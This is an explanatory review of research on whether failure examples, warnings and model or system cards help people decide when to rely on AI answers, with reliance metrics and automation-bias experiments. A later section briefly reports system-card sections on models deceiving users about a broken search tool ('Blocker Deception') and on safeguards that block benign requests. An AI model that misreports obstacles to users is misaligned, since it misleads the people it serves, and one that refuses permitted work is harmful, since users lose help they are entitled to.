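# Do concrete failure examples in AI documentation improve users' reliance decisions?

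## What a failure example is meant to do, and how reliance is measured

AI developers describe where their systems go wrong in model cards (short standard documents on a model's purpose, performance and limits), tutorials and on-screen notices. Some of this material consists of failure examples, each showing users a specific input the AI got wrong, its output and the right answer. The examples are meant to help users accept the system's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

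*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked people to pick out fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that labeled each review genuine or deceptive, and partway through showed them some of the AI's mistakes. For one mislabeled review, the on-screen feedback explained that the AI had counted "hotel", "Monaco" and "I" as signs of deception, though they were neutral in that context. If the AI labels the next review deceptive, the user has to decide whether to accept that label. They have learned something about the AI from the mistake, but it is hard to say what. The AI may have trouble with reviews that contain a proper name, with reviews in the first person, or only with that one review.

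### Four kinds of failure information

The least informative alternative to a worked example is a general warning, such as "this AI can make mistakes". It applies to every answer equally, so it gives the user no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave some participants an overall accuracy figure, telling them that the AI was 90% accurate. A user can infer from this that about one answer in ten will be wrong, but not which one. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, object that high accuracy scores can raise people's trust without helping them tell which cases deserve it.

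A failure pattern describes a kind of input on which the AI often errs, ideally with the error rate. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of telling users that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. Someone must first find the pattern, but once the developer has specified which emails are affected, the user only has to notice that an email is a marketing email.

A worked failure example shows the user a real input and a real mistake, but the user has to work out which other inputs the AI would get wrong. It also doesn't show how often the AI fails, since a single misjudged review is as consistent with an AI that fails on 5% of such reviews as with one that fails on 95%. Developers can address both problems by describing the failure pattern and giving its error rate alongside one or two examples.

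*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the AI when its answer differs from their own. It divides the loss from imperfect decisions into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases, even when the overall rate is fine. A general warning or an accuracy figure mainly affects the overall rate. Failure patterns and examples are supposed to reduce discrimination loss, which is the only reason to take the extra trouble of writing them. But a vivid example may act only as a strong general warning, so that users follow the AI less often without getting better at judging when to follow it.

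### From one failure to a better decision

A failure example helps only if users recognise new cases that are similar to it and don't apply its lesson to cases that aren't. When they reject the AI's answer, their own answer also has to be better.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, put recognition into a mathematical model. The user starts with a prior rule about when to follow the AI, for instance "follow it whenever I am likely enough to be wrong myself". Each teaching example then adds a region in which a learned lesson replaces the prior rule. When a new case z arrives, the user compares it with each example zᵢ and applies the lesson of that example if

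K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ

where K measures how similar the two cases seem to the user and γᵢ is a threshold that the user sets for that example. If several examples pass the threshold, their lessons go to a vote weighted by similarity. If none does, the user falls back on the prior rule.

The effect of a failure example depends largely on the threshold γᵢ. If it is very high, the user applies the lesson only to near copies of the example, which they may never meet; if it is low, they also apply it to cases the AI handles well. Mozannar and colleagues want a region wide enough to generalise and narrow enough to stay coherent, but they concede that the user sets the threshold and nobody observes it. One reader of the hotel example may conclude "distrust the AI on reviews that mention Monaco" and another "distrust the AI".

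Not every failure holds a lesson for users. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can identify, from random errors, which don't. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is better than you on average and never follow it if it is worse. An example of a random error is misleading even when it is accurate, because it suggests that the AI is worse on similar cases when it isn't. A sample of real but untypical errors can mislead in a similar way.

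Users who know where an AI tends to fail must still do better than the AI on those cases to gain from overriding it. An AI that often fails on some kind of case does not always fail on it, as Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) stress in their definition of a failure pattern in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. For example, an AI might name the right species for 90% of all birds but only 60% of gulls. A warning about gulls is justified, but a user who can name only 40% of gulls unaided will do worse by setting the AI aside, however well they have learned the warning. Rejecting the AI's answer also leaves every other species open, whereas rejecting a verdict that a hotel review is deceptive leaves only one answer, that it is genuine. Cabrera and colleagues therefore ask for information that helps a user decide both whether to override the AI and how.

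Much therefore depends on what the user knows about the task. Zhang and colleagues argue that well-judged trust helps only if the person can contribute knowledge that the AI lacks, so in one version of their experiment, participants predicting people's incomes could see marital status but the AI could not. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, argue that a good mental model (the user's beliefs about when an AI succeeds and fails) is not enough for appropriate reliance, and that the user's learning of the task also matters.

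### Answering first, then seeing the AI

Reliance describes whether a user adopts or rejects the AI's answer. Over-reliance means adopting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. To find out whether the AI's answer changed the user's decision, researchers need to know what the user would have decided without it. They usually use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which the user answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. In *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), for example, people identified birds from photographs without help, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation.

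The first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues drop the four in which the user and the AI agree from the start. If a user gives the same answer throughout and the AI gives it too, nobody can tell whom the user was relying on. Four outcomes remain:

| User's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
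|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers its upper half and relative self-reliance (RSR) its lower half:

RAIR = correct reliance on the AI ÷ (correct reliance on the AI + under-reliance)

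RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RAIR is the share of cases in which the user switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the user was first wrong and the AI right. RSR is the share in which the user kept their own answer, out of those where the user was first right and the AI wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues expect that no one will in practice, partly because people have no basis for detecting random errors.

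Team accuracy, a simpler measure, is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's help. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the team is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found the answer-first design in 20 of them. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only 10 used RAIR and 9 used RSR. Studies also define "over-reliance" differently. The older definition includes cases where the user and the AI independently made the same mistake, which RSR leaves out.

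### A warning that removes errors and benefits together

Suppose a user and an AI disagree in 30 cases. In 20 of them the AI is right and the user is wrong, and the user switches to the AI's answer in 8, so RAIR is 8/20 = 0.40. In the other 10 the user is right and the AI is wrong, and the user keeps their own answer in 6, so RSR is 6/10 = 0.60. The user then reads a warning about the AI's mistakes, becomes more sceptical, and faces another 30 cases with the same split.

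| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a right AI answer (of 20) | 8 | 5 |
| Holds on to a right answer of their own (of 10) | 6 | 8 |
| RAIR | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Under-reliance | 12 | 15 |
| Over-reliance | 4 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 30) | 14 | 13 |

Over-reliance halved, but the user's decisions got slightly worse. A study that reported only over-reliance would count the warning a success. RSR rose by more than RAIR fell (0.20 against 0.15), but the fall applied to twice as many cases. The user therefore lost 20 × 0.15 = 3 correct decisions and gained 10 × 0.20 = 2. With 20 cases of each kind, the same shift would have raised the total from 20 to 21. Whether more scepticism helps thus depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree, and the same increase in scepticism loses more correct decisions when the AI is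 better.

Suppose there are 70 more cases in which the user and the AI agree from the start, 60 times rightly and 10 times wrongly, and the user keeps those answers. Over all 100 cases, the user alone is right in 70 and the AI alone in 80. Team accuracy is 74% before the warning and 73% after it. Both figures are below the AI's accuracy alone, so by the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, reliance was not appropriate at either point. The warning's effect on reliance looks large in RAIR and RSR, but it lowered team accuracy by only one percentage point because the user and the AI already agreed in most cases.

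### Why trust and agreement cannot settle the question

Asking users how far they trust the AI is easier than measuring reliance but is a poor substitute, because trust is an attitude and people often act against it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client who distrusts an adviser but still follows the advice, having concluded that it is the best option available. Someone else may trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A lower trust rating after a warning would be equally consistent with the user above, who got worse, and with a user who had learned exactly which answers to reject.

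Counting how often users agree with the AI at least measures behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they accept the right answers. Schoeffer and colleagues take ten two-way decisions and an AI that is right on seven of them. A user who accepts seven of the AI's answers has an agreement rate of 70%, whichever seven they accept. If they accept all seven right answers, their final accuracy is 100%. If they accept one wrong answer and reject one right one, it drops to 80%. Two such swaps give 60% and three give 40%. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and accepts 70% of each, can expect to be right in 58% of cases.

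The 100 cases above show the same thing. Before the warning, the user's final answer matched the AI's in 82 cases (the 70 undisputed cases and 12 switches, 4 of those to a wrong answer). The team got only 74 cases right, even though that rate of agreement looks almost ideal for an AI that is right 80% of the time. The "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer, fell from 12 in 30 to 7 in 30 after the warning. This shows that the user relied on the AI less, but not whether they relied on it better.

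RAIR and RSR have weaknesses too. Many real decisions include no independent first answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that people who have given one may anchor on it, giving it too much weight in the final decision. Anchoring would lower RAIR and raise RSR for reasons unrelated to failure information. The ratios can also miss a benefit. If users learn from the hotel example how to read reviews, their first answers improve, and some cases drop out of the count before the AI's answer appears.

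Guo and colleagues object on more basic grounds to judging each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right. That measure counts a user who sensibly follows an AI with a 90% chance of being correct as over-relying one time in ten. It also treats cases where the user's answer and the AI's were about equally likely to be right the same as cases where one was clearly more likely to be. They would instead measure how much worse a user does than an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

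Finally, team accuracy can hide successful learning. A user may realise that the AI is likely to fail on a problem, rightly reject its answer, and still get the problem wrong. Stringham and colleagues therefore propose scoring how well users predict the AI's errors.

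## What model cards tell users about failures

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card in response to failures that developers had not documented. Companies had already put commercial face-recognition systems into use when researchers found that the systems made disproportionate errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Any documentation with such models gave very little detail about where they performed badly.

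The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, three of which deal directly with failures. Under "intended use", developers list out-of-scope uses, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Under "factors", developers name the groups of people, the equipment and the surroundings that may affect performance, such as a camera's lens or poor light. Under "quantitative analyses", they report results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older men.

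These are all failure patterns, and the quantitative section gives their error rates. None of the prompts requires a failure example, so a developer can complete the card without showing any input that the model got wrong.

### Which error rates a user can apply

One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs, and it includes four error rates:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
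- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

Someone deciding whether to accept an answer can see the model's label but doesn't know whether it is correct, so only the last two rates directly describe their situation. The difference can be large. Suppose the model has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, and two users each run it on 1,000 photographs.

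| | 100 of 1,000 faces smile | 500 of 1,000 faces smile |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly labeled "smiling" | 90 | 450 |
| Wrongly labeled "smiling" | 45 | 25 |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 5% |

With the same model, the first user should expect one "smiling" label in three to be wrong, and the second only one in nineteen. The false discovery rate on a card therefore holds only for users whose cases resemble the test data, which here were photographs of celebrities. The sample card reports a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so users with similar cases have reason to double-check "smiling" labels on older men.

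The other sample card covers a classifier that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", a pattern any moderator could recognise. But the card reports performance as "pinned AUC", which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments about a group across all cut-offs. A moderator cannot use this to work out how often a flagged comment containing "gay" is harmless. The developers had largely evened out performance across groups by the fifth version, so a moderator who still remembered the old weakness might reject correct answers.

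Mitchell and colleagues wrote mainly for people who choose, build on or regulate models, and for people affected by a model's decisions. A company can read a card once and reject a model that doesn't suit its purpose. An employee who has to use the model must decide whether to rely on each answer, and the card was not designed for that decision. Mitchell and colleagues left it to future work to study how different readers interpret and use the information. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

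### What developers write in practice

Most evidence on real model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) counted 74,970 models there in October 2022, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords that mark the standard sections and found a training section in 74.3%, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The cards of the 100 most-downloaded models were fuller, but only 39% had a limitations section.

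Many limitations sections contain little about the model's failures. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by theme and found that 27.2% of the sections covered limitations of the model itself and 30.1% covered limitations of the training data. Only 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, so fewer than 5% had one that covered the model's own limitations. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" appeared in 11.6% of limitations sections overall, but in 89.2% of those on the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models.

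The sentences that Liang and colleagues reproduce vary greatly in how useful they are to users. One developer gave only a general warning that the training data was unfiltered internet text and might contain all sorts of biases. Another wrote that a summarising model might leave out information from the end of a text longer than 1,024 tokens. A user can check a document's length and read the end themselves, so this warning is useful even without an example or an error rate.

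Only 26.9% of evaluation sections gave results, and these tended to be averages over a whole test set. Liang and colleagues point out that such averages can hide systematic errors in particular subgroups, the errors that model cards were meant to reveal.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller survey, examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. The cards were chosen to cover a range of model types and sizes, so the difference from the earlier 15.4% may be due as much to the selection as to better documentation. Stating out-of-scope uses also gives people limited help in deciding when to rely on a model, because it doesn't identify which answers to doubt when they use the model as intended.

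### An experiment that measured downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether more detailed cards affect downloads. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were missing or no longer than 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers uploaded them in two batches, a week apart, and compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. For comparison, they tracked 92 similar models that kept their sparse cards or had none.

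In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. That explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference between the batches.

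Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that the cards helped anyone decide whether to rely on the models' answers. People download a model to try it, and a fuller card may encourage them just by making the model look well maintained. An honest account of failures might reduce downloads for a good reason, if it led people with unsuitable tasks to choose another model.

### Failures in the system cards of 2026

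The 2018 template works best for a model with one task, such as detecting smiles. *EvalCards* (2025) criticises it for predating general-purpose models and for having no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Developers of the leading general-purpose models now publish much longer documents called system cards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages. Even a reviewer writing in a series of posts on new system cards skipped parts of it (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

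According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about one page, starting on page 19, to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The following 50 pages cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and how well people can monitor the model. The section on hallucinations is the most useful one for a person deciding whether to believe an answer.

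That section's only subsection covers the model's performance on cases users had flagged. Comparing a new model with an older one on such cases is sensible. But people flag conversations that stand out, so the error rate on flagged cases is not the rate to expect on ordinary questions.

Published scores also depend on how the model was tested. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" (Fortune, 2026). Effort is a setting for how much work the model puts into an answer, so someone using a different setting may see more errors than the published scores imply. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

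Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes one failure that ordinary users are likely to meet. Safeguards stop the model from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Anthropic states that these safeguards will also block some benign or borderline uses. This statement describes a failure pattern because it identifies the fields, though the pattern is broad. It includes neither a failure example, such as a harmless question that the safeguards blocked, nor a frequency.

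When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, it reported that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes cases where the safeguards worked as intended, so the share of sessions with a mistaken block must be lower. It is also an average over all users, so the rate could be much higher for some of them. For example, if the safeguards step in during 4% of sessions and half of those interventions are mistakes, 2% of all sessions contain a mistaken block. If one session in ten concerns biology or cybersecurity and all the mistakes occur there, the rate in those sessions is 20%.

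A biology teacher who read the statement about safeguards could expect an occasional refusal and keep another source at hand, although they could not predict which questions would cause one. But the statement would not help them decide which of the model's biology answers to accept when it does answer.

OpenAI's cards also cover failures that an ordinary user would struggle to spot. The GPT-6 Astra card's section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users includes a subsection on a broken search tool. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". Knowing how a model behaves when its search tool is broken helps only users who can tell that it is broken. Developers who build products on the model can more easily act on this information, because they can check whether the tool worked and alert the user if it didn't.

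### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants, to give instructions for use to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, cover performance for specific groups of people. A provider can meet these requirements by describing patterns of failure without giving examples, though the Act's preamble recommends illustrative examples of a system's limitations where appropriate. Because the instructions are owed to the deployer, a recruiter who uses the system may never read them. The Act as adopted in 2024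 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

### How people read the documents

For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people as they worked through different kinds of model documentation and thought aloud. The first ten were specialists in machine learning, language processing or AI ethics, and the next 20 were analysts who used models at work but weren't experts in them. The specialists saw a standard card for a model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence, a report on the model's performance for different kinds of sentence, and a mock-up of an interactive card. The interactive card was meant to let readers type in their own sentences, upload their own data and check performance on groups of inputs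 they defined.

Several specialists found the existing documents hard to read. A language-processing researcher compared the standard card to the summary of an academic paper, and an ethnographer objected to the jargon. A doctoral student said that people without training in machine learning don't necessarily know what to look for or ask, and a research director wanted suggestions for which groups of inputs to examine. A postdoctoral researcher looking at a chart where each point represented a sentence wanted to read the sentences themselves to make the abstract display more concrete.

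An interactive model card lets readers produce their own failure examples. Someone who types a sarcastic complaint and sees the model label it positive knows at once that the model is wrong. But this works only when readers can judge the right answer themselves, which a patient entering a list of symptoms usually can't do.

Crisan and colleagues propose that documentation should encourage "productive skepticism", prompting readers to question a model instead of trusting it by default. Their interviews are good evidence of what readers find confusing or missing, but they don't show whether sceptical readers make better decisions.

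Bogucka, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) did measure performance on a task. They designed an "impact assessment card", a short presentation of an AI system's risks and benefits, with the help of three focus groups totalling 12 people. They then gave either the card or a full impact assessment report to 235 participants, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public. Each participant had to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In each of these three populations, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails than those with the report.

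The result is a reason to doubt that a document of several hundred pages is the best way to inform people, although the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the card's brevity and how much from its design. The email task resembles the decision Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, whether to adopt a system at all. Participants did not judge any of the system's answers, so the experiment does not show whether a card helps people decide when to rely on those answers.

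To find out whether a model card's contents improve users' reliance decisions, researchers would have to vary what the card contains, assign the versions at random and score the decisions people make with the AI's help. An onboarding study on detecting traffic lights, for instance, gave every participant a card about the AI, so it could not isolate the card's effect.

Doctors have also described what they would want from such a document. For *Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019), researchers interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted general information at the outset, including the AI's known strengths and limitations and what its developers had designed it to optimise. They compared this to what they learn about a colleague they ask for a second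 opinion, such as the colleague's standards and how these fit with their own.

The comparison with a colleague suggests that failure information can help in ways that error rates alone can't. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade borderline tissue more severely can adjust for it, because they know both where the error occurs and its direction. Failure examples could convey that direction if they were typical. A follow-up by much the same team bears more directly on reliance than a list of what users want. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021) describes training materials that the team developed for pathologists to study before using an AI assistant, and how those materials affected the strategies pathologists then used with it.

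## Being told a system can fail or seeing it fail: plant-control experiments

Many model cards warn users only in general terms that the system makes mistakes. A decade before model cards existed, psychologists who studied control rooms compared a similar warning with direct experience of a failure. All participants heard that an automated aid could go wrong, and some also saw it go wrong, but none read about failures. The researchers then recorded how carefully participants checked the aid.

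### A simulator that records every check

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation in which one person oversees a spacecraft's life-support system, much as an operator oversees a plant. The system normally keeps oxygen, temperature and other conditions within set limits by itself, but the operator has to deal with faults such as leaking or jammed valves and broken sensors. When something goes wrong, an automated aid raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis and a list of steps to take. A repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

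The operator can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes. These readings appear only when the operator clicks on them and disappear after ten seconds, so the click log records what each person looked at and when. Two side tasks take up some of the operator's attention: recording a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol that appears at random.

A trained operator can tell whether the AI is right by opening the relevant readings, whereas someone judging a hotel review has no sure way to tell. Lack of ability is therefore not the main obstacle to catching the AI's errors. In a later experiment with the same simulator, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that 92.9% of people working without the aid correctly identified a fault that the aid misdiagnosed, while up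 to half of those working with the aid accepted its false diagnosis.

Researchers use "complacency" to mean insufficient checking of an automated system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself, and it can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, which is what over-reliance usually means. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not raise an alarm. This is also over-reliance, but the operator is relying on the absence of an alarm and so has no displayed answer to question.

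In *Automation* (1998), a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much a monitoring aid increases omission errors. Eighty students carried out simplified flight tasks, half of them with an aid that failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

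### Missed alarms in training

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, then returned on another day to work with the aid. The researchers told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it.

For half the students, the aid handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, but every diagnosis it gave was correct. These students recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on this record after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about the missed alarms.

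Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th faults, misdiagnosed the 14th and handled the rest correctly.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm was on | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
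| Relevant readings checked before a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Commission errors at the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Most people were unprepared for the first missed alarm despite the warning. Every group received a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect.

The gap between the groups had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm. By then, the students who had only heard the warning had experienced one real failure, and that seems to have been enough. They caught up without any coaching, which counts against the explanation that the experience group did better at first because the experimenter had coached them in spotting unannounced faults. The main benefit of the training was that people experienced their first failure where it could do no harm.

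The missed alarms made people watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, but they did not make people check the aid's diagnoses. By the time the false diagnosis appeared, every student had worked through at least two missed alarms, and the experience group four, yet about three-quarters accepted it. Those who rejected it had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Checking diagnoses more would therefore probably have helped, though the students who checked most may also have been more careful in other ways.

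With so few people, the lack of a difference in commission errors is weak evidence. If the missed alarms had cut these errors from nine people in 12 to six in 11, the drop would not have been statistically significant. But Bahner and colleagues report that the same laboratory found the reverse pattern in 2006, when Manzey, Bahner and Hueper exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. The trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not look at the system more often when no alarm was on. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that people who see one function fail become more careful with that function rather than with the whole system.

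Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because it means operators can tell the reliable parts of a system from the unreliable ones. The students' response was also reasonable, since every diagnosis they had seen in the experience condition before the 14th fault was right. But it means that a single failure does not make people watch for a different kind of failure in the same system. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of each function. If failure examples work the same way, an example of a chatbot inventing a reference might lead users to check references but not arithmetic.

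### A second false diagnosis

Another experiment by the laboratory, also with 24 people, included rare false diagnoses in training. The trainees who saw them checked later diagnoses more fully, but the training did not eliminate complacency. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a false diagnosis, compared with roughly 75% in the study of missed alarms. Because the samples were small and the set-ups differed, neither figure is a good estimate of how often operators make such errors.

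Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*. They trained 88 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand and admitted only those who passed a test. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and told them always to cross-check its diagnoses. Each session ended with a false diagnosis, after either five or 20 correct ones. For half the students, the aid had also misdiagnosed the first fault.

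Nine of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not seen an earlier failure followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had seen one. The difference is statistically significant, but it would have narrowly missed significance if one more person in the second group had followed the diagnosis.

Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure also checked more. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap lasted throughout the two hours. Trust fell sharply after the early failure, then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses. A researcher who asked only about trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off, even though the students were still checking almost everything.

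People can open a reading without taking it in, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, five had opened every reading that would have exposed it. When the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was well below normal.

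The same problem appeared in another experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues, where 18 people followed a false diagnosis, although 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. An instruction such as "always verify the output" may therefore lead people to carry out the checks faithfully but with little attention.

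### Instructions to verify and to be sceptical

People can know that an aid makes mistakes and still follow its wrong advice. Students in Skitka's first experiment estimated, on average, that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when they were actually right 94% of the time. The students still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges and a map on the same screen showed that those instructions were wrong.

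Skitka then tested three kinds of training on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second learned that they had to. The third group also learned that they had to, after the experimenters explained what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

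Students who were told that they could verify averaged 3.84 commission errors out of a possible six. Those told that they must verify averaged 3.31, but Skitka did not count this difference as an effect. Displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports the same difference between the two kinds of error. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people a moment to check, whereas a missed event does not.

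Explaining a specific kind of mistake thus worked better than telling people to be careful, and users did not have to experience a failure first. But the explanation covered the users' own errors, not which of the aid's instructions were likely to be wrong.

A more recent experiment at Paderborn University (Peters and Scharlau, 2025, *Interacting with fallible AI*) tested a general instruction to be sceptical of an AI. The 131 participants classified images, either geometric shapes or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. They first classified 216 images alone and, at least a day later, did so again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had in fact constructed the advice, which was 90% accurate at first, then 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and finally 90% again.

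Both groups learned that the AI was very good but could make errors. The neutral instruction encouraged people to make use of its advice. The sceptical instruction added that errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to them, and it told people to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The comparison is therefore between a mild warning and a stronger one. The counts that Peters and Scharlau report give these results:

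| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| RAIR | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| RSR | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Team accuracy | 79.4% | 79.2% |

RAIR and RSR are approximate here because people gave their first answers in a separate session and might have changed some of them even without advice. Still, the instruction clearly made almost no difference. The advice raised people's accuracy from about 66% on their own, but the teams were no more accurate than the AI alone.

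The main analysis used d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart regardless of any general preference for one of them. It is defined as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. The advice raised d′ by 0.85 with the sceptical instruction and by 0.89 with the neutral one. People with the sceptical instruction gained slightly less from right advice, and there was no clear sign that wrong advice harmed them less. The paper's abstract describes the instruction as worsening performance. Its discussion is closer to the numbers, describing no change with a small tendency to get worse. In only one of the four sub-experiments did the instruction appear to help.

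Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to chatbot disclaimers. They cite an experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout did reduce over-reliance, so a single notice at the start may be an especially weak warning.

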